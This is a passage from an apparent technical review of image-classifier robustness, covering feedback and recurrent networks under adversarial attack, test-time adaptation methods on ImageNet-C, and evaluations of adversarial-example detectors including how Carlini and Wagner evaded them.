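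h ← h + η(g − h)

Here g stands for the generated features and η is the step size, which was 0.1 in the main CIFAR-10 test. If a feature is 2.0 and the feedback path generates 1.0, the new value is 1.9. Another forward pass with the adjusted features gives new label scores and switches, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of iterations.

After the first pass, the feedback also changes how the layers respond. An ordinary ReLU unit passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. In CNN-F, the unit first reverses the sign of its input if the generated feature at that position is negative. An input of 2 therefore gives an output of 2 when the generated feature is 0.01, but 0 when it is −0.01.

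Huang and colleagues prove that a forward pass with these units computes p(y | h, z) for their generative model, if all categories are equally likely and two other quantities in the model stay constant. The proof justifies the form of one step, but it does not show that the iterations reach the correct label, and it sets no limit on what an attacker can achieve.

### When a better-informed attack does worse

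In the CIFAR-10 test, Huang and colleagues combined CNN-F with adversarial training and compared it with an adversarially trained network that had no feedback. They attacked CNN-F in two ways. One computed perturbations against the answer from the first pass, before any feedback, and the other went through all the iterations to the final answer. For each, they used PGD and SPSA, a method that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs by trying random changes. With a budget of 8/255, the average accuracies over three training runs were:

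| Attack | Without feedback | CNN-F, final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% |
| PGD through all iterations | 42.31% | 49.35% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% |
| SPSA through all iterations | 66.61% | 51.46% |
| Transfer from the network without feedback | – | 66.19% |

Huang and colleagues report that the lowest average accuracy under any single attack rose from 42.31% to 48.90%. An attacker who could pick the most effective of these attacks for each picture would do at least as well as the best single attack, and probably better.

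PGD on the first pass was slightly stronger here than PGD through all the iterations. It was also stronger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, against networks without adversarial training. PGD through all the iterations should have been the strongest attack, because it works on the computation that produces the final answer, while the first-pass answer is later revised. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The units that change sign have no usable gradient at the jump, so the attacker has to approximate it, and the approximation then has to pass through a network several times deeper than the original. The gradient through all the iterations is therefore probably poor, and the failure of that attack is little evidence of the network's robustness.

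The SPSA results are a stronger reason for caution. SPSA through all iterations lowered CNN-F's accuracy to 51.46%, compared with 66.61% for the network without feedback, so feedback made the network about 15 points less robust to an attack that needs no gradients. PGD lowered accuracy 24 points further than SPSA did on the network without feedback, but only 2 points further on CNN-F. For a variant of CNN-F that averaged its answers over all iterations, accuracy was 68.76% under PGD through all iterations and 68.80% under SPSA, so the gradient gave the attacker almost no advantage. PGD on the first pass, however, lowered the same variant's accuracy to 44.60%.

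These numbers match the usual signs of gradient masking. If an accurate gradient helped the attacker as much against CNN-F as against the plain network, accuracy would fall to about 27%. That is only an extrapolation, but it shows how easily the reported 6.6-point gain could become a loss. Huang and colleagues also suggest choosing settings that resist the attack through all iterations when the attacker cannot see the intermediate steps. That advice relies on secrecy, since a white-box attacker would attack the first pass instead.

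Nobody appears to have published a later adaptive attack on CNN-F. Such an attack could replace the sign change with a smooth function, as BPDA does, add up the errors from several iterations to give the gradient shorter paths, and restart many times. Until someone runs one, 48.90% is an upper bound that may be far too high.

### Is the feedback responsible?

A network with feedback often differs from its baseline in other ways. It may have more weights, do more computation, or start from luckier random weights. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) controlled for these differences better than most studies. All the networks had three convolutional layers, processed a CIFAR-10 picture for ten time steps, and had recurrent connections within each layer. Half also had feedback from the top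 layer to the bottom one. The networks without feedback had wider layers, so that both kinds had about 1.6 million weights.

They also varied dropout, a training method that silences units at random, here each with a probability of one half. They trained ten copies of each combination independently, for a total of 40 networks. All four combinations reached about 70% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and the networks without feedback did slightly better.

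Under Gaussian noise, feedback made networks less accurate without dropout but more accurate with it. Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate of the four types of network under heavy noise, and they also reached their answers sooner. Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout stops units from depending too closely on one another, while feedback keeps the activity of the whole layer within a compact range of patterns. Measurements of the first layer fit this account. Activity varied along fewer independent directions after the feedback signal joined the input signal, and in networks with both feedback and dropout this happened on clean, noisy and attacked pictures.

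In the noise test, the researchers drew new noise at every time step, so each network received ten noisy versions of the same picture. Averaging ten independent versions reduces the noise by a factor of about three, and a recurrent network can learn to do something similar. All 40 networks had this opportunity, so it does not by itself explain the difference that feedback made. But the result applies more directly to a video of a still scene than to a single noisy photograph, where the noise is the same at every step.

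The only adversarial test was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step. Greco and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate two-layer network and applied them to all 40 networks, which makes this a transfer attack. Networks with both feedback and dropout were again the most accurate as the attack grew stronger. At the larger budgets, feedback also helped without dropout, which it did not do in the noise test. At the largest budget, 0.05 of the brightness range or about 13/255, all four kinds of network classified roughly a third or more of the pictures correctly, far more than an ordinary network does under a white-box attack. The experiment shows that perturbations from one weak network affect networks with feedback less than networks without it, but it does not measure what an attacker could do with the feedback network's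 own weights.

Calhas and Oliveira (2025) addressed a different confound, the extra computation, in *Deep Feedback Models*. Their network sends part of its output back to the input five times, each time combining it with the image for another complete pass. A decay factor shrinks the contribution of successive passes from 1 to 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. This decay makes the network settle whether or not it has found the right answer.

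On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the feedback network scored 41.83% without noise, against 36.31% for the ordinary ResNet-18. Under the heaviest noise, the scores were 27.80% and 26.04%. The lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8 as the noise increased, although Calhas and Oliveira present the results as greater resistance to noise. The feedback network looks more like a better classifier overall than one that removes noise. Both networks had also trained on noisy pictures, and the feedback network made five passes for every one that the ResNet-18 made.

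A more informative test used photographs of the retina with eight kinds of corruption absent from training. Calhas and Oliveira added a control network that made the same number of passes but received zeros instead of feedback. They scored each network by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Averaged over the eight corruptions, the feedback network scored about 0.013 higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.009 higher than the control, so roughly a third of the small gain came from repetition alone. Feedback helped most when the pictures lost brightness or contrast, but under Gaussian noise the feedback network scored 0.691, below the ResNet's 0.701.

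*Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025), by the same researchers, uses a related design to sort each pixel into a category instead of labelling the whole image. The network had to find one irregular polygon in an artificial image, with Gaussian noise in both training and testing. The quality score, which is 1 for a perfect outline, averaged 0.84 with feedback and at most 0.52 without. This is the largest effect of feedback in any of these experiments, but the task was also the simplest, with two categories and 200 training images. When the researchers removed the decay factor and another stabilising step, the score stayed at 0.84 although the network's internal state no longer settled. The network therefore did not need to converge to give a good answer, and convergence would be a poor sign that an answer is correct. Neither of the two studies included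 an adversarial attack.

### More rounds of refinement, and a model of the fly

Researchers can test the number of rounds on its own in a network that repeatedly refines one estimate. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this with RAFT, which estimates the motion between two video frames and can refine its estimate any number of times. The researchers simulated an object approaching the viewer and trained a small extra network to judge from RAFT's activity whether the object would hit or miss. The attacker could change the pattern on the object's surface, so the perturbation grew and moved with the object. PGD ran for 100 steps and computed gradients through the whole system, including the program that drew the scene.

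Accuracy under PGD was similar with 1 and 6 rounds of refinement and substantially higher with 12. A second white-box attack, which searches for the smallest harmful change, succeeded less often as the number of rounds increased. But extra rounds made no difference against a gradient-free attack or against perturbations transferred from other networks. They helped with noise or flicker in the frames but made the system more vulnerable to fog and jerky motion. In a version of RAFT that the researchers trained on coarser input, the number of rounds had little or no consistent effect.

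If the extra rounds removed the perturbation, all the attacks should have become harder. Instead, the benefit appears only when the attacker computes gradients through the rounds, as one would expect if the longer computation merely makes those gradients less reliable. Garcia-Duran and colleagues are more favourable and call repeated refinement a candidate for robustness to white-box attacks. The gradient-free attack may also have been too weak to reveal a real difference, and the experiments used only one trained network of each type. An attack that follows the rounds more carefully, with a loss at each one, would help to separate the two explanations.

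The main subject of the study was FlyNet, whose wiring comes from a map of the connections in a fruit fly's visual system. It has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections, but training adjusts only 734 numbers. FlyNet coped well with flicker and other common video corruptions but failed under optimised attacks. Two comparison networks worked in the same way but lacked the fly's detailed wiring, and both were more robust than FlyNet under almost every kind of perturbation, including every adversarial attack. FlyNet has sparse recurrence and updates only once per frame, so the results are weak evidence about feedback in general, but they do count against the idea that copying a biological circuit makes a network robust.

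The fly's wiring in fact seems to bring a known biological weakness. In an illusion called reverse-phi, the contrast of a moving pattern flips between frames, so that bright parts become dark and dark parts bright. Flies then turn as if the pattern were moving the other way. A classic model of motion detection explains why. It compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later:

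g = ⟨ Cᵢ(t − τ) · Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) · Cᵢ(t) ⟩

C is brightness relative to the scene average, i is the point nearer the centre, j is its outer neighbour, τ is a short delay, and the brackets denote an average over all such pairs and times. When an object approaches, its image expands, so a bright edge (+1) passes the inner point and then the outer one. The first product is then +1, and g is positive. If the contrast flips before the edge reaches the outer point, the edge arrives there as −1, the first product is −1, and the object seems to recede.

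Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that their adversarial patterns also made g negative. They then searched for patterns that lowered g as far as possible, without using FlyNet. These patterns reduced FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3 on trials where the object was going to hit, whereas patterns that raised g left it above 0.8. An attacker who knows which property of the image a network depends on may therefore not need its weights or gradients. Recurrence offers no protection if every round depends on the same property.

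### A high score from coupled oscillators

The highest robustness figure for a recurrent network comes from a design without feedback from later layers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built from units that behave like small arrows of fixed length. At each step, an arrow turns according to its own learned rotation, the image and the neighbouring arrows. If a perturbation turns a few arrows the wrong way, their neighbours can pull them back. The aim is similar to that of stable neural differential equations, which are meant to make small differences between inputs fade during the computation. The network has three blocks with three steps each, and the arrows start in random directions every time.

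Before training on labels, the network learned to predict one altered view of a picture from another. It had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averaged the gradient over 20 runs. The best adversarially trained network scored 74.97%, but under the standard version of AutoAttack, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Without the first stage of training, the oscillator network scored 64.98%. An ordinary ResNet that went through that stage had almost no robustness. When the oscillator network's arrows could turn in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell sharply.

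Habibi and colleagues tested their network more thoroughly than the other researchers tested theirs. They ran PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, the gradient-free Square Attack, and a transfer attack from a ResNet-50, partly to look for gradient masking. However, these are all general-purpose attacks, and the network combines repeated computation with fresh randomness, both of which have misled evaluators before. If the starting directions strongly affect the gradient, 20 runs may be too few to average out their effect.

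An adaptive attack could average over hundreds of runs, or target the directions of the arrows after each step as well as the final answer. Attackers could also fix the starting directions to remove the randomness. If accuracy stayed near 76% under such attacks, this would be the first strong evidence that recurrence alone can rival adversarial training.

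## Tests on noise, blur and weather: models that adapt to each image

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, without using labels, whereas a network with feedback revises its activity but keeps its weights fixed after training. Adaptation suits natural corruption because fog or a dirty lens affects many pictures in a similar way, so what the model learns from one picture can help it handle the next. Researchers mostly test it on one family of benchmarks, which doesn't include adversarial attacks.

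### What ImageNet-C measures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 simulated corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Three are kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and four are digital effects (changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption comes in five severities, so every picture has 75 damaged versions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to smaller pictures.

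Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark's score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s,

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage. If a network's average error rate in fog is 30% and AlexNet's is 60%, the network's value for fog is 50. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Much of that improvement comes from better accuracy on clean pictures. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, ResNets scored worse than AlexNet.

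An average over 15 corruptions is weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of damage. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusion, translation or rotation. For the conditions it does cover, some evidence suggests that simulation is good enough to rank models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examined models that label every pixel of a street scene, and found a very strong correlation between their scores on simulated corruptions and on real driving pictures taken in adverse conditions.

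The list also becomes less useful once models have trained on similar damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, but blurred and heavily compressed photographs are common on the web, and many current models learn from web pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Among the models tested, scores had levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

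### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel (the map of responses to one learned feature), these layers subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both stored from training. Fog lowers an image's contrast, which changes the typical responses. The stored values then no longer match those responses, so later layers receive numbers outside their usual range.

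Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, passed a batch of damaged images through the network, measured each channel's mean and variance at every normalisation layer, and mixed them with the stored values:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

Here μₛ is the mean from training, μₜ is the mean over the n new images, and N is the number of images the training statistics count as. The variance follows the same rule. Suppose a channel averaged 4 in training and averages 2 in fog. With N = 16, one foggy image moves the mean only to 3.9, but 64 move it to 2.4. The method leaves the weights unchanged and needs no gradients.

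This method lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image at a time, 65.0 with eight, and 62.2 with the full set of images for each corruption. It also improved all 25 architectures in a standard software library, often by about 10 points. Since the method only shifts and rescales each channel, much of the information needed to recognise the object must survive the corruption. Predify's feedback also improved ImageNet-C scores, but only after tuning on noise.

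The gain disappeared in networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. One barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger one got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Most vision transformers have no stored statistics to replace, because their normalisation layers compute new ones for each image.

### Making predictions more confident

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the categories:

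H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% frog, 30% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.90. If the model becomes more confident and predicts 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy falls to 0.39, and complete certainty gives 0. The formula does not use the true label, so entropy can guide adaptation without labels.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, found that predictions with low entropy were more often correct on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Their method normalises each batch with the batch's own statistics and predicts the labels. It then takes one gradient step to lower the average entropy of the predictions, adjusting only the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies after normalising. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network. The new values apply from the next batch onwards, and changes accumulate.

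On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 49.9% with recomputed normalisation statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, recomputing the statistics reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from recomputing the statistics.

Lowering entropy helps only if the confident answers are mostly right. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

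### Practising another task on the test image

Test-time training adapts a model using a task whose answer is known, rather than the model's confidence. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a network with two output branches on top of shared early layers. One branch names the object, and the other predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both branches learn during ordinary training. When a test image arrives, the system rotates copies of it, trains the shared layers for ten steps to identify the rotations, and then classifies the image. It restores the original weights before the next image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

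The version that resets lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 22.8% to 21.5%. At the highest severity, the online version gained more than 24 points on the three types of noise and 38 on pixelation. The network evidently learns much more about a corruption from thousands of similar images than from one.

Rotation training lowered accuracy on subjects that look plausible at any angle, such as a frog photographed from above. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead hid 75% of the patches in each test picture and trained the network for 20 steps to fill them in, resetting it after every picture. Across the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, accuracy averaged 43.3%, compared with 32.1% for the same network without the extra training and 34.4% for a fixed network with fully trained weights. Accuracy rose by 19 points on elastic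 distortion but by less than one on brightness.

### Making altered copies agree

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) designed MEMO to work on one image without special training beforehand. The method makes several randomly altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions for them and computes the entropy of that average. It then adjusts all the model's weights by one step to lower this entropy, classifies the original image and resets the model.

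MEMO averages the predictions before computing the entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model is 90% sure that one copy shows a frog and 90% sure that another shows a cat. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the mean of the two entropies is also 0.33, the same as if the model had called both copies frogs. But the averaged prediction is half frog and half cat, with an entropy of 0.69, and MEMO can lower it only by making the copies agree.

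MEMO reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 69.9. Normalising with single-image statistics, which is part of MEMO, gives 71.4 on its own, so the entropy step contributed 1.5 points. For a transformer that was already fairly robust, MEMO lowered the mCE from 49.4 to 40.6. Minimising the mean of the separate copies' entropies instead gave 41.2, so most of the benefit came from making the predictions more confident, and making them agree across copies added little.

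### Changing the image instead of the model

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, left the classifier unchanged and moved the picture back towards the training distribution. Their diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) uses a diffusion model that has learned from clean ImageNet pictures. It first mixes the damaged image x₀ with random noise z:

x_N = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · z

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the number of steps N increases. More noise hides more of the corruption, but also more of the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise over N steps. After each step, DDA shrinks and re-enlarges both the input and its current estimate of the clean picture, so that only coarse structure remains. It then adjusts the image to reduce the difference between these coarse versions. This keeps the frog in place while the model redraws the fine detail. Finally,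 the classifier predicts labels for both the damaged and the redrawn picture, and the system averages the two predictions.

The averaging protects against bad restorations, which occurred with fog and low contrast. The comparison with the input raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy pictures from 19.5% to 48.7%, but lowered it on blurred pictures from 13.9% to 12.0%. Noise is mostly fine detail, which the shrinking discards. Blur leaves the coarse structure as it was, so the comparison pulls the restoration back towards a blurred picture.

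Gao and colleagues compared DDA with methods that update the model, using three classifiers and the highest severity. For the Tent rows in this table, they mixed all 15 corruptions together:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| MEMO | 24.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| DDA | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Tent, shuffled batches of 64 | 3.9% | 44.1% | 51.9% |
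| Tent, batches of 64 sorted by category | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Tent, one image at a time | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For the two newer networks, updating the model works better than changing the image, provided the batches are large and well shuffled. DDA gives the same result whatever the batch size or order, but takes 13.5 seconds per image. DiffPure, a purification method designed to remove attacks, scored below the unadapted model on all three networks.

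DDA's advantage depends on which corruptions are tested. On ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered that of the two newer networks. A redrawn picture may also still differ from those the classifier was trained on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a remedy called SDA, which fine-tunes the classifier in advance on pictures generated by a diffusion model. *SteeringTTA* (2025) keeps the classifier frozen and uses its provisional labels to guide the restoration, which risks reinforcing labels that are wrong.

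### Small, mixed and sorted batches

The lowest figures in the table are close to 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 categories gives. *Tent* identifies single images as a danger because the easiest way to reduce the entropy of one prediction is to put all the probability on the category the model already rates most likely. Methods for single images avoid runaway changes by resetting the model, as MEMO does, or by keeping most of the weight on the training statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did with N = 16.

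Recomputed statistics fail on mixed corruptions for a different reason, which is that a single mean cannot suit both fog and noise. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics only reduced the error rate from 61.1% to 60.9%. Gao and colleagues mixed only the most severe versions, and recomputing the statistics lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 10.3%. One remedy is group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image. A ResNet-50 trained with it had an error rate of 57.3% on the shuffled set without any adaptation.

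Gradual change is easier to handle than sudden change. When Sun and colleagues steadily increased the noise over a stream of CIFAR-10 pictures, errors rose more slowly with online test-time training than with a fixed network. If fog suddenly gives way to noise, however, the model has to start adapting from settings tuned for fog.

Sorted batches are a problem in practice because a camera may see only cars for an hour. The batch statistics then reflect both the cars and the weather, so normalisation removes part of what distinguishes a car from other objects. Entropy minimisation causes a second problem because every step rewards greater confidence in the category that currently dominates. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) groups skewed categories, single images and mixed corruptions as "wild" conditions, and tests methods on networks with group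 or layer normalisation, neither of which needs batch statistics.

### Collapse to one category

When Zhang and colleagues let MEMO's changes accumulate from one image to the next in preliminary tests, the model tended to give the same label whatever the input. A model that does this with complete certainty has an average entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Resetting the model after each image prevents this, but also discards what it has learned about the weather.

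Several methods are designed to prevent the collapse while still letting the model learn. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that updates on high-entropy images can lower accuracy, so a method called EATA skips those images. EATA also penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), another method, SAR, searches for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy, so that a misleading batch should do less harm.

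The same survey lists methods that maximise mutual information. They lower the entropy of each prediction but raise the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, so a model can't score well by labelling every image "frog". MEMO instead lowers the entropy of its average prediction, because it averages over copies of one image, which all show the same object, while a batch usually shows many objects. If a batch contains only frogs, raising the entropy of the average pushes correct predictions away from "frog".

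Longer tests give better evidence of stability. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, which is a short run compared with a camera's year-round use. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a harder test, repeating the whole sequence of corruptions 20 times. It examines methods such as CoTTA, in which a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher, supplies labels for the copy that is learning.

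### Malicious images in a batch

When a model adapts to a batch, one user's answer depends on other users' images. An attacker who can submit images to a shared system could therefore change the answer for another user's image without altering that image.

Suppose a channel's values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 63 ordinary images, and the attacker adds one image that produces a value of 16 throughout that channel. The batch mean rises only to 0.25, but the variance rises to 4.9. The normalisation layer now divides by a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 1, so the signal from every other image shrinks by more than half. The attacker's image does not have to look natural or stay within a perturbation budget, because its label is irrelevant. An attacker who knows the model and the rest of the batch can also use PGD, since the victim's scores depend smoothly on the attacker's pixels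 through the shared mean and variance. With Tent, the harm can continue into later batches, because the altered scales and shifts carry over.

Giving more weight to the training statistics limits the damage. With N = 64, the variance in the example would be 3.0 instead of 4.9, but the correction for real fog would also be half as strong. Resetting the model after each batch stops the effect from spreading to later users. Methods that treat every image separately, including MEMO and DDA, prevent this attack, although an attacker can still alter the image to be classified.

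### Results in 2025 and 2026

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) compared recent methods on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 55.5% without adaptation, 58.8% with Tent, 62.7% with SAR, 65.9% with CMF and 66.1% with FOA. CMF filters the information it takes from a changing stream so that the model forgets less. FOA adjusts a few extra inputs and internal activations without gradients, using both entropy and feature statistics. The 0.2-point gap between CMF and FOA is smaller than the expected variation between runs, about 0.3 points. Accuracy on low-contrast images improved most, from 32.6% to 66.0% with FOA. On average, FOA added about 11 points, far less than the 37-point difference between the unadapted transformer and the unadapted ResNet-50 in the 2022 tests, which scored 18.7%.

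Sabour and colleagues also propose a method that trains small add-on layers to make a model's internal activity for a damaged picture resemble its activity for a cleaner one. The method reached 78.2% on CIFAR-100-C, against 75.7% for the best earlier method, PEA. However, they trained the layers for each corruption on the other 14 in the benchmark, so the layers tested on one of the three kinds of noise had already been trained on the other two. On ImageNet-C the method scored 60.7%, below FOA.

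Vision-language encoders such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, and classify a picture by finding the category name that fits it best. Severe corruption still lowers CLIP's accuracy, despite its training on web pictures. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C without adaptation. TDA, which stores features from earlier test images and compares new ones with them, reached 25.8%, and the paper's own method reached 26.3%. Under Gaussian noise, TDA lowered accuracy from 13.0% to 9.6%. Stored features are of little use if noise has already spoiled them. Methods that adjust the encoders did better in the comparison by Sabour and colleagues. BITTA, which updates normalisation parameters in both the image and the text encoder, reached 22.5% under the same noise.

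Adapting a model to each image can raise its accuracy but make its confidence a poorer guide to which answers to reject. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. On ImageNet-C, PEA raised the transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 64.5%, but its calibration error grew from 11.5 to 33.4 points. BITTA increased CLIP's calibration error from 4.1 to 18.0 points.

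## Attack experiments on detectors

A system can use a separate detector to decide which answers to reject. The detector computes a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold, without changing the image or the answer. Designers usually set the threshold on clean images so that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, causes false alarms. An alarm can be useful even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) suggest that after an alarm, a drone could return to its base or an online service could block whoever sent the image.

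### What detectors measure

Feature squeezing checks whether the model's answer survives a simpler version of the image. Xu and colleagues simplified images in two ways, by using fewer brightness levels and by smoothing out differences between nearby pixels. The model classifies the original and the simplified image, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

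score(x) = Σₖ | pₖ(x) − pₖ(squeeze(x)) |

Suppose the model gives a clean picture 90% for frog and 10% for cat, and after squeezing gives 85% for frog and 15% for cat. The score is 0.1. An attacked picture of the same frog might get 5% for frog and 95% for cat, but 80% for frog and 20% for cat after squeezing, for a score of 1.5. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that different types of attack need different squeezers, so the full detector combines several.

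With about 5% false alarms, the combined detector caught 98% of attacked images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks then known. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues largely left such attacks to future work.

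MagNet, which Meng and Chen introduced in 2017, measures how well a second network, an autoencoder, can copy the image. The autoencoder compresses an image into fewer numbers and expands them into a full picture again. It is trained only on clean images, so it should copy attacked ones less well. The score, called reconstruction error, is the average difference between the image and its copy. For example, the copy of a clean frog image might be 3 brightness levels too bright in half the places and 3 too dark in the rest. If an attack shifts every value by 8 and the autoencoder still produces the same copy, the gap is 11 where the two differences add up and 5 where they oppose each other, so the average rises from 3 to 8. If the attack shifts every value by only 1, the gaps are 4 and 2, and the average stays at 3. Reconstruction error can therefore reveal a perturbation only if the autoencoder's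 ordinary mistakes are smaller than the perturbation, which is easier to achieve with digits than with photographs.

Other detectors look inside the classifier. They record a layer's activity for many clean images and measure how unusual a new image's activity is. One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D²(x) = (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)

Here a(x) is the layer's activity, μ_c is its average for the predicted category c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. Suppose a layer has two unrelated features, with averages of 5 and 1 for frogs and variances of 1 and 0.25. An image with activity (7, 1) has D² = 2²/1 = 4. An image with activity (5, 3) is also 2 away from the average, but in the feature that normally varies less, so D² = 2²/0.25 = 16.

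Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances from an image to nearby clean images. If doubling the radius around the image takes in four times as many neighbours, the local dimension is 2, and if eight times as many, it is 3. Attacked images should have higher values because a perturbation can push an image away from normal data in many directions.

### How Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors

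Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed within about a year. They began with their own attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a target category t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the score for category i before the model converts scores into probabilities. The loss ℓ keeps falling until the target category leads all others by κ, and the constant c balances this goal against the size of the change. To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds a penalty for looking suspicious:

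minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) ), where ℓ_D(x′) = max( s(x′) − τ, 0 )

Here s is the detector's score, and the penalty disappears once the score reaches τ, a level that counts as normal. One of the ten detectors estimated how densely the network's internal activity for clean training images clusters around its activity for the image being tested. Carlini and Wagner attacked this detector with τ set so that the attacked image had to look more normal than half of the training images.

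If the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier by adding one more category, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x)

where D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra category scores 15 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it scores 5 and loses. An ordinary attack that makes the merged network answer "cat" has therefore fooled both parts.

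| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Evaded every time, with changes about 10% larger |
| A separate network that sees the image | Detects 98% on MNIST | Evaded every time, with changes about 10% larger |
| A separate network that sees internal layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, with changes 34% larger |
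| Minor patterns of variation in the pixels | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Only the main patterns of variation in the pixels | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Patterns of variation in internal layers | Detects 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms, at its first stage | Attack not needed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Fails on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images | Attack not needed |
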